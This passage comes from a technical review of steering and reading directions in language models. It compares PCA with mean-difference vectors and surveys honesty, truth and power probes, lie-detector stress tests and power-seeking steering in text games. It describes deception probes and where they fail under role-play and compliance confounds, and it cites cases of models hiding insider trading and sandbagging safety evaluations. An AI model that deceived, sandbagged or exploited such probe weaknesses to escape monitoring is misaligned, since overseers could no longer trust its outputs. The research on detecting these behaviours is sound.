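Vogel's honesty vector is an example of that normal use, and her post describes no alternation in the order of subtraction. The vector made the model lie to its boss, even though the software would have discarded the mean of the differences if it centred them. The case in the last row of the table may explain why. Vogel cut her factual statements at many different points, and the persona may have affected the activation much more at some points than at others. The differences would then vary mostly in the strength of the persona's effect, which centred PCA could still find. Nobody has tested this explanation on her data. If it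 is right, her method would have worked less well if the persona had shifted every activation by the same amount.

EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for fast model steering, offers both kinds of PCA. Its "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the difference vectors, so with ordinary centring it loses the shared shift. Its "Center PCA" first finds the midpoint of each pair, c = (h₊ + h₋)/2, where h₊ is the positive activation and h₋ the negative one. It then runs PCA on h₊ − c and h₋ − c for all the pairs together. These two vectors are d/2 and −d/2, so the overall mean is zero and the covariance is (mmᵀ + S)/4. Dividing a matrix by 4 doesn't change its eigenvectors, so "Center PCA" gives the same direction as uncentred PCA on the differences.

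Confusingly, the method with "center" in its name is the one that keeps the shared shift. The "pca_center" option in *repeng* also keeps the shift if it subtracts each pair's midpoint. *Steering Vectors*, another Python library based partly on Zou and colleagues' paper, gets the same result by including every difference in both orders.

Xu and colleagues also have a rule for choosing the sign of the component v. They average the dot product of v with the positive activations and with the negative ones, and reverse v if the positive average is lower. The positive average minus the negative one is m · v, where m is the mean difference. The program therefore uses the labels to compare v with m, but keeps only the sign of the result. If v has length 1, dividing m · v by the length of m gives the cosine between them. A cosine near zero would mean that PCA had found something almost unrelated to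 the average effect of the prompts, and that even the sign was close to arbitrary.

Such errors can affect published software for a long time. The notes for IBM's *Activation Steering*, a library that accompanied a 2024 paper, list a July 2025 fix for a bug named "PCA_centering". A month later, the library's developers made a new pairwise PCA method the default, explaining that its results are closer to the paper's.

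### The case for the mean difference

The mean difference avoids the question of centring altogether. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that it is also the best possible steering vector in a precise sense. They look for the one vector v that, when added to every negative activation, brings it as close as possible on average to its positive partner. They measure the error as

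L(v) = average of |h₊ − h₋ − v|²

where the bars denote length. Their theorem is that the mean difference gives the smallest error, whatever the distribution of the pairs, provided that the means are finite. The proof is short. The gradient of L is 2v − 2m, which is zero only when v = m, and since L is convex (bowl-shaped), that point is its minimum. Another way to see it is to split the error into two parts:

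L(v) = |m − v|² + total variance of the differences

The choice of v affects only the first part, and v = m reduces that to zero.

In the original four-vector example, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the mean difference (3, 0) gives an error of 5, and no steering gives 14. Adding the uncentred component (1, 0) gives 9, because it has the right direction but is too short. Adding the centred component (0, 1) gives 15, which is slightly worse than no steering.

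The result is a version of the familiar fact that the mean is the constant with the least squared error. Unlike the first principal component, it doesn't depend on the choice of units.

Im and Li also criticise PCA using an idealised case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. The mean difference is then exactly v\*, but the differences have no variance, so their first principal component is undefined. Im and Li present this as a failure of Zou and colleagues' method.

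That failure happens only if the experimenter subtracts in the same order every time and then centres the differences. With Zou and colleagues' alternating signs, half the differences are v\* and half are −v\*, so all the variance lies along v\* and PCA finds its direction perfectly. The criticism therefore applies to same-order, centred methods such as "pca_diff", but not to the formula that Zou and colleagues gave for functions. That formula still has one limitation, which is that PCA returns a vector of length 1, so the experimenter must work out how far to push.

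### Im and Li's comparison on Llama 2

Im and Li tested the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, using multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people). Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite. They made each contrastive pair from two copies of a question, adding the letter of one answer to the first copy and the letter of the other answer to the second. They steered at layer 13 and used separate validation questions to choose the best coefficient. To steer towards the behaviour, they tried values from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and to steer away from it, they tried the corresponding negative values.

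The table shows the percentage of questions on which the steered model chose the answer that showed the behaviour. A good vector should give a high percentage when added and a low one when subtracted.

| Behaviour | Mean difference added | Mean difference subtracted | PCA added | PCA subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 16 | 68 | 48 |
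| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Refusing requests | 90 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 12 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 18 | 58 | 30 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 28 | 56 | 48 |

The mean difference did better than the PCA vector in both directions for all seven behaviours. Adding the PCA vector gave the same accuracy for refusal as subtracting it, and for self-awareness the model chose the self-aware answer slightly less often when the vector was added than when it was subtracted. Some of the smaller gaps are less certain because the percentages are all even, which suggests only 50 test questions per behaviour. The gap between 62% and 56% for wealth-seeking could therefore come from three questions.

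Im and Li don't report the unsteered model's score, so it is hard to tell how much each vector changed it. The PCA results for refusal give one estimate. The average probability of the target answer was 64.5% with the vector added and 63.0% with it subtracted, so the unsteered figure should lie between them if the effect changes steadily with the coefficient. For corrigibility, a vector from PCA on the activations themselves gave 63.9% and 63.1%, which suggests a similar starting point. The mean difference reached 85.7%, so on this estimate it added about 22 percentage points.

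Another of Im and Li's results conflicts with that estimate. On corrigibility questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by an average of 44 points, to at most 56%. For the overall average to reach 85.7%, these questions could make up no more than about 32% of the test. The unsteered model would then have chosen the corrigible answer at most about 32% of the time, half as often as the PCA results suggest. The two results may come from different coefficients, but Im and Li don't give the coefficient that produced the 44-point drop. The baseline and the size of the improvement therefore remain uncertain.

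The comparison also didn't control for the vectors' lengths. Im and Li scaled the PCA vector to length 1, so with a coefficient of at most 3 it could move an activation by at most 3 units. The mean difference kept its own length, which could be much greater. This difference can matter. Im and Li also steered with the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of answer. For corrigibility, this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and they attribute its smaller improvement to its length. A fairer test would give all the vectors the same range of lengths.

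Their plot of the corrigibility activations is better evidence against the PCA direction, because it doesn't depend on how strongly the model is steered. Activations for corrigible answers and for the opposite answers separate clearly along the mean difference but not along the PCA vector, which is nearly at right angles to the separation. Centred PCA would produce this result if the differences were all taken in the same order, and Im and Li's definition of the method doesn't alternate their sign.

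The question format could have caused the same failure even with alternation. The two prompts in a pair end in different letters, so their difference reflects the letters as well as the behaviours. If the target answer is option A in some questions and option B in others, the letter part changes sign from pair to pair. It then cancels in the average but adds a lot of variance, like the nuisance of 4 or −4 in the table of toy examples, so no version of PCA would find the behaviour.

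Im and Li's scores are consistent with this explanation. For five of the seven behaviours, PCA on the differences and PCA on the activations themselves gave accuracies within two points of each other, whether the experimenters added or subtracted the vector. Both methods may have found the same dominant direction, and the answer letter is an obvious candidate. But this is a guess from the scores, and checking it would require comparing the vectors with the difference between the two letters.

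### Least error and best effect

Im and Li's theorem concerns distances between activations at one layer, but an experimenter usually cares about the text the model produces. Later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. They also process the altered activation nonlinearly, so the vector that brings the activations closest to the target does not necessarily have the most useful effect on the output.

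The theorem also deals only with moving negative activations towards positive ones. In practice, experimenters add the vector regardless of what the model would have done. On questions where Llama 2 already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by as much as 53 points for survival instinct, while adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. Adding the full difference to an activation that already has the property can make it overshoot.

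Im and Li's tests of free-form answers show the gap between error and effect more directly. They added and subtracted each vector with a coefficient of 1, had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 10 how well the answers matched the behaviour, and took the difference between the two ratings. The mean-difference vector had the largest effect for four behaviours, but the classifier's vector had a larger one for corrigibility (7.58 compared with 2.28), survival instinct and wealth-seeking. The PCA vector's effect never exceeded 0.14, though this may be because the vector, with a length of 1, was too short.

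Xu and colleagues report a case in which PCA did better than the mean difference. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and computed their vectors from truthful and false answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 50.6% of the multiple-choice questions right without steering, 56.8% with the mean difference and 62.7% with PCA. When the same model wrote its own answers, the mean difference was slightly ahead, with 45.9% compared with 45.3% for PCA and 43.5% without steering. The mean difference was also slightly ahead in both formats on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues label the method only as "PCA", so it is unclear whether they used the version that keeps the shared shift or the one that discards it.

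## Tests of reading: can honesty and power be detected along a direction?

A direction can also be used to read a model's activations without adding anything to the model. The reading claim is that the dot product of the direction and an activation shows whether a concept is present. The hard part of testing this claim is finding texts that differ only in honesty.

### Truth, honesty and playing a part

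Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. By this definition, a medieval physician who recommended bleeding for a fever could be honest and wrong. An actor playing that physician would say the same false thing without believing it or lying to anyone. Zou and colleagues derive their honesty direction from instructions to play a part, so the model may be acting in the same way.

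They make a similar distinction for power. A scene in which a judge passes sentence contains plenty of power but perhaps no ambition, while a beggar may crave power he doesn't have.

| Concept | Text given to the model | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Questions with right and wrong answers | Whether the answer is true |
| Honesty | True statements, after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person | The instruction |
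| Amount of power | Descriptions of scenes, ranked by how much power they involve | The scene |
| Power-seeking | Text with an instruction to pretend to be "an ambitious, power-seeking" or "a docile, power-aversive" person | The instruction |

### Reading an instruction to be dishonest

The honesty direction identified the instruction in more than 90% of held-out examples. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest prompts, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Zou and colleagues don't name the model for this result.

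The task is easier than it sounds because the prompt contains the answer, and a search for the word "dishonest" would score 100%. The experiment does show that a single direction is enough to detect the instruction's effect at later tokens. But the statements after the instruction were all true, so a high score can't show that the direction distinguishes lies from honest statements.

Another flaw in the design is that the prompts pair plain facts with both instructions. Stating a fact obeys the instruction to play an honest person and disobeys the instruction to play a dishonest one, so a direction that separates the two sets of prompts could reflect obedience as much as honesty.

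Zou and colleagues then tested conversations that contained no instruction about honesty. In Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, another open chat model, the reading indicated more dishonesty when the model claimed self-defence after a killing than when it admitted copying a friend's homework. The conversations also differ in subject, so the mention of a killing alone might have affected the reading.

Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by summing the readings from the middle 20 layers. In another example, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must now report a D−. The model said it would tell the truth, adding that it might be tempted to lie "and say that I did better". The detector's dishonesty score rose on those words even though the model was rejecting the lie, which is a false alarm if the goal is to catch lies. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector also responds to activity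 associated with lying, such as thinking about its consequences.

### TruthfulQA and the 13-billion-parameter model

For truthfulness, Zou and colleagues did vary whether the answers were true. They tested the directions in the three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, where each question has one right answer and several tempting wrong ones. They don't report the accuracy expected from guessing, but it is well below 50%.

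They compared the reading with two ways of getting an answer from the model without using its activations. The standard method picks the answer whose text the model gives the highest probability. The other, which they call the heuristic, asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and weights the steps by their probabilities. The examples for PCA came from three sources: 50 science exam questions, five examples written by the 13-billion-parameter model, and six questions that normally accompany TruthfulQA, with false answers added.

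| Model size | Standard | Heuristic | PCA, exam questions | PCA, model-written examples | PCA, TruthfulQA's six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

Every reading beats the standard method by a wide margin. The heuristic is the fairer comparison, since the template for the reading also prompts the model to consider how truthful an answer is. The readings beat the heuristic by 23 to 27 percentage points for the smallest model and 7 to 11 for the largest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain is 2.8 or 3.9 points with two of the sources, but the reading is 0.7 points worse with the exam questions. The exam-question result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials, so it isn't good evidence of a difference in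 either direction.

Zou and colleagues infer that models often know the right answer but give another, which they call dishonesty. The 70-billion-parameter model did have information that the standard method missed, since just asking it for ratings recovered nearly three-quarters of the largest gain. But people can repeat a misconception so often that it becomes the most probable text, and assigning it a high probability is weak grounds for calling a model dishonest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that older benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, often conflate a model's lack of knowledge with deception.

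Averaged over the three sizes of LLaMA-2, similar readings beat prompting with the same number of examples on each of five ordinary question-answering benchmarks. The largest gain was on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, where the 70-billion-parameter model went from 52.4% to 72.1%. On CommonsenseQA, the same model did worse with the reading than with prompting, at 75.1% compared with 78.5%.

### Power compared with probability

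Zou and colleagues report accuracies for five concepts: 92.6% for probability, 90.7% for risk, 85.0% for morality, 81.0% for utility (how good a situation is for the person in it) and 72.5% for power. For concepts with ranked pairs of texts, such as power and probability, the direction is correct when it gives the higher score to the text with more of the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. The power direction was better than chance but wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

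The datasets are too different for the gap to show that models represent power less clearly than probability. Zou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write events at set levels of likelihood, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely but not impossible", which should produce some easy pairs. A description of an unlikely event may also be unlikely text, so a direction that tracks surprising wording could score well too. The power scenes cover ten kinds of power, including expert, political and military power. The experimenters paired these scenes using the rankings, and found that pairs with a larger difference in power gave directions that generalised better.

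All five figures concern judgements about a text, not detection of whether a model is inclined to seek power. Zou and colleagues say the role-playing instructions worked better for detecting that inclination, but they support this with an example rather than an accuracy figure. When Vicuna-33B-Uncensored considered threatening children with a firearm to get money, the readings for immorality and power-seeking both rose. The immorality reading also rose on the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent, "if one exists".

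### How the prompt affects the reading

Accuracy depends heavily on the template around the text. For utility in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, it dropped sharply when the prompt contained only the scenario, without the request to consider the happiness in it. The direction therefore measures something the model computes when a prompt raises the question. The model may not compute it, or may compute it in a different form, when it is doing something else. A monitor in ordinary use would have to work without such a prompt.

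Zou and colleagues also warn that a small fraction of their benchmark runs may score much lower than average. With only a few examples and thousands of dimensions, the first principal component sometimes captures a superficial feature that the examples happen to share.

In another test, they added a randomly chosen user opinion about how truthful an answer was. They report that this affected the readings less than the model's own ratings, but their figures for TruthfulQA are mixed. With LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the reading at the last token fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, and the ratings fell from 50.3% to 39.5%. At the token "truth" in the template, the reading barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.2%. So the user's opinion affected the activations along the truthfulness direction, and how much depended on which token the experimenter chose.

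### Truth across different kinds of statement

A better test of a truth direction is to find it with one kind of statement and use it on another. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with the LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, and added versions with "not". They explicitly set aside deception and compliance with instructions and studied only whether a statement is factually true, so nobody in these texts is lying or playing a part.

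In the two larger models, true and false statements of the same kind separated clearly when plotted along the first two principal components. The direction of separation sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it was opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so a direction taken from one kind would have swapped the true and false labels on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

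Marks and Tegmark suggest that a smaller model may represent something like close association. For example, the statement that Beijing is in China is true, and Beijing and China are closely associated. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association. A direction for association would look like a truth direction in tests that only use sentences without "not". Using both statements and their opposites to find the direction means association no longer separates true from false, and this improved accuracy on other datasets. When trained on number comparisons and their opposites, every type of probe they tried scored above 95% on Spanish translations in the two larger models.

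They also checked whether the direction only tracked how probable the text was. The correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement was 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negated versions. Probes for probable text did well where the correlation was positive, but did worse than chance on some datasets where it was negative. The truth probes must therefore have used more than probability. They could still have been detecting what people commonly believe, since all the statements were uncontroversial.

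### The most prominent feature

Marks and Tegmark mostly used labels to find their directions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, asked what happens without them. Their main target was contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues had introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It runs each question through the model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to turn the activations into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that each answer is true. The two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The training therefore minimises

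(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions a cat and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found what the model represents as true.

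They also tested PCA on the differences between the two activations, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. PCA did well with ordinary prompts. The experimenters then added the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, to the end of both prompts in each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while the first component identified the added word with high accuracy. The difference between a "positive" and a "negative" prompt evidently depended on the added word, since subtraction would otherwise have cancelled it.

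A more realistic distraction had the same effect. The experimenters told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and added a random opinion from her to each prompt. PCA then recovered Alice's opinion and no longer classified the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may simply have detected whether the answer in the prompt matched the word Alice used. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

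PCA was more reliable in another experiment, where Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the model had to infer what she would say next. Nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, but PCA gave the correct answer.

These experiments did not use Zou and colleagues' templates, so they don't show that the honesty direction is wrong. They do show that PCA finds somebody's opinion instead of the truth when the opinion varies more, which is how the failure that Zou and colleagues saw in occasional runs can become the usual result.

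### From truth probes to lie detectors

Later work mostly used labelled examples and larger models. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on situations far from the training examples, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the best of their methods at telling deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. This comparison is relevant to a monitor that must avoid false alarms on ordinary conversations, but a probe could do well on it partly by detecting the topic, since few ordinary conversations involve concealing a crime.

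In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on versions fine-tuned for reasoning.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* describes an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, which classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the relevant belief is about. Detectors that scored well on one type of lie often failed on another, especially when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. A detector that reads activations would be most useful in those cases, because a person reading the text would miss the lie.

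### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went back to the confusion between honesty and role-play, and included Zou and colleagues' PCA direction among eight existing probes. They had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly, and a person checked the results. This gave 8,916 responses.

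Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the PCA direction scored 0.921. But all the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and all the false ones followed a character's, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. The experimenters therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt, which kept the persona constant and varied only the truth of the answer. For example, a conspiracy theorist gave either the claim that the Moon landing was shot on a film set or the assistant's statement that the landing was real.

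They also made three artificial tests in which the true answer is at a disadvantage:

- **Likelihood.** A game awards points for wrong answers, and after a series of examples the model considers the wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it is free to give either answer.
- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

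| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' PCA direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Nearly the same examples, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" after the answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
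| True and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Although the PCA direction came from true statements alone, it still ranked the true answer higher 82% of the time when the persona was held constant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' logistic regression on nearly the same examples fell below chance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PCA, because the instructions differed by a word and the two directions came from different layers (34 and 22).

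On the compliance test, the PCA direction scored the true answer higher only about 7% of the time. This would be expected if the direction partly tracks obedience, as the design of its prompts allows. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on bare true and false statements, with no instructions, scored 0.070. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat training itself links honesty with obedience, because it teaches models to be honest and a dishonest statement therefore also goes against what they have learned to do.

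Probes that did badly on the brackets test did not always do badly on the personas. The probe that used true and dishonest answers to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table but almost the best score with a shared persona. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three artificial tests but scored 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounds remain. The failures with a shared persona recurred in both Gemma models they tried and were often worse than in Llama.

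Arguably, these probes haven't failed. A model playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the ordinary sense, so a probe that classifies "the Earth is flat" as sincere may be right about the character. von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because false information can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. Detecting an intention to deceive would require a different test.

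They trained their new probe on simple true and false statements and on questions the model had been instructed to answer incorrectly. Its perfect scores on the artificial tests are unsurprising, since they chose the training examples to remove those confounds. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training. Even so, all the conversations had a single turn, and no model had more than 70 billion parameters.

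### Information the model may not use

A truth direction could be like a car's odometer, which is a good indicator of the car's age, though winding it back doesn't make the car younger. The activations contain a lot of information about the text, and the later layers may not use the part that a probe reads.

Two directions can classify statements almost equally well but differ in how much they change a model's output. Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression and the mean difference to find truth directions from statements about cities, and the two directions had very similar accuracy on Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the activations of false translations along each direction and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as confident as for a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference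 scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.58 and 0.55.

High accuracy also does not single out one direction. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly found a direction that predicted deception, removed it and looked for another. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Predicting deception accurately from one of these directions therefore does not show which of them, if any, the model relies on.

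A direction can also steer a model while detecting truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference from text that was unrelated to facts and varied only in how probable its last word was. The resulting direction was a poor truth detector, but shifting false translations along it scored 0.70. This may have worked because probable translations are nearly always true, though Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unanswered questions.

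## Measured interventions: adding and removing directions

To test whether a model uses a direction, an experimenter has to change the activation along it and measure the effect on the output across enough cases to rule out a lucky example.

### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues compare two of their four kinds of experiment to methods from biology. Termination experiments resemble lesion studies, in which a neuroscientist removes a piece of an animal's brain tissue and checks which abilities the animal has lost. Recovery experiments resemble rescue experiments, in which a geneticist disables a gene, puts it back and checks whether the organism recovers.

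| Test | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the reading | The activations contain information about the concept | Whether the model uses that information |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and compares the output with a baseline | Changing the direction changes the output | Whether the model normally works this way |
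| Termination | Removes the direction and measures the loss of ability | The model needs the direction for the task | Whether the direction is enough without the rest of the activation |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the direction | The direction is sufficient for the ability | Whether the first step really removed everything |

Adding a direction gives limited causal evidence, because a large push may change the text through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Removing a direction stays closer to how the model normally works, because it takes away only what the model itself computed. But if the removal has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information along another direction or compute it again in a later layer.

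### The 18-point gain on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues' best-known manipulation result is an improvement of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, under the standard scoring method, from steering LLaMA-2-Chat towards truthfulness. Their contrasting instructions were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They computed the fixed vector from a general collection of instructions rather than TruthfulQA's questions, to avoid leaking information about the test.

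| What they changed | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Added the difference between the two instructions' last tokens | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Added the first principal component (the reading vector) | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Added a contrast vector, recomputed for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The 18.1-point gain, from 35.9% to 54.0%, comes from the contrast vector. The fixed principal component raised accuracy by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 6.5 in the larger. In the smaller model, it was only 0.4 points better than simply subtracting one instruction from the other, a variant of Turner and colleagues' activation addition.

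To make a contrast vector, the experimenter runs the current question and answer through the model under both instructions and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Zou and colleagues multiplied the difference by 0.25 and added it at every third layer over most of the model's depth. They started with the earliest of these layers and recomputed the difference before each later addition, because changing one layer affects all later ones. The procedure takes more than three times as much computation as running the model normally.

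The contrast vector's success shows that an instruction's effect on a particular question can be measured and then amplified. It doesn't show that a single direction controls truthfulness, because the vector can point in a different direction for every question. Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its standard score, so amplifying an instruction's effect isn't quite the same as prompting. They also acknowledge the weakness of the fixed vector, which pushes every activation in the same direction whatever the input.

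A modest gain from the fixed vector is still evidence for the steering claim, but the lack of a random-vector control is a reason for caution. Another is that the 13-billion-parameter model's own ratings of truthfulness reached 50.3% without steering, about eight points higher than the fixed vector, although the two figures come from different scoring methods.

### Power-seeking in text games

Zou and colleagues studied power using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which a model chooses a character's actions. The benchmark measures how many points the character earns, how much power it gains, and how immorally it acts. The researchers averaged the scores over 30 games.

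| Model and control | Points | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, no control | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, no control | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from power lowered the power score by about 6% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger, with almost no loss of points. Steering toward power had a much smaller effect, raising the larger model's power score by only 0.1.

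These models had adapters, which are small trained matrices attached to the attention weights, so the result is not evidence about adding a direction without retraining. The training target for each activation was the original activation plus α times the contrast vector plus β times the reading vector, which is the first principal component. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0 for honesty and kept these settings for the games, so the principal component had no part in the target and the result is not evidence about it either.

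The contrast also combined two concepts. One instruction was to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character and the other a "power-aversive and moral" one. The power score might therefore have fallen only because the model had become more moral.

### Five ways to find a utility direction

Zou and colleagues compared several estimators in a separate experiment on utility. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of short scenarios, one of which was better than the other for the person in it. They tried five ways to find a direction:

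- subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love";
- PCA on unlabelled scenarios;
- K-means, which sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters, followed by subtraction of one cluster's centre from the other's;
- the mean difference between high-utility and low-utility scenarios;
- the weights of a logistic regression trained to separate the two kinds.

The correlation test used each direction to classify new scenarios. The manipulation test cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. The termination test removed the direction and measured the drop in accuracy. There was no recovery test.

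The direction found by logistic regression gave the most accurate readings but had little or no effect when added or subtracted. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector did well at reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. The PCA and K-means directions had substantial effects in all three tests (reading, steering and removal), and the mean difference did best overall.

The logistic regression result matches what Marks and Tegmark found for truth in a model of the same size. The "Love" minus "Hate" result is a reason for caution about steering, because a vector can change the output even when the model performs well without that direction.

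In the manipulation test, Zou and colleagues scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier, a program that rates whether a text sounds positive or negative. They counted a vector as successful if the continuation sounded more positive with the vector added than with it subtracted. But "I cried all the way home because the scan was clear" describes very good news in words that such a program might score as sad. The vectors could have changed the tone of the story without improving anyone's situation. That would also explain why a vector made from two emotional words did so well. The experiment shows that PCA found a direction that affects something close to cheerfulness, but not whether that direction affects utility.

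### Five hundred concepts on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *AxBench*, comparing steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts came from labels that other researchers had generated automatically for features of these models. They include the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in program code, and are often closer to topics or particular words than to honesty or power.

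For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write responses that included it. They computed each method's vector from 144 examples, then steered the model while it answered ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, the same for relevance to the request, and the same for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets

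3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

and an answer with a zero in any category gets 0. A vector therefore can't do well by filling the text with bridges until it stops making sense.

They scaled the vectors from PCA, the mean difference and the probe to length 1, which avoids the unequal lengths that made Im and Li's comparison hard to interpret. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text.

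| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
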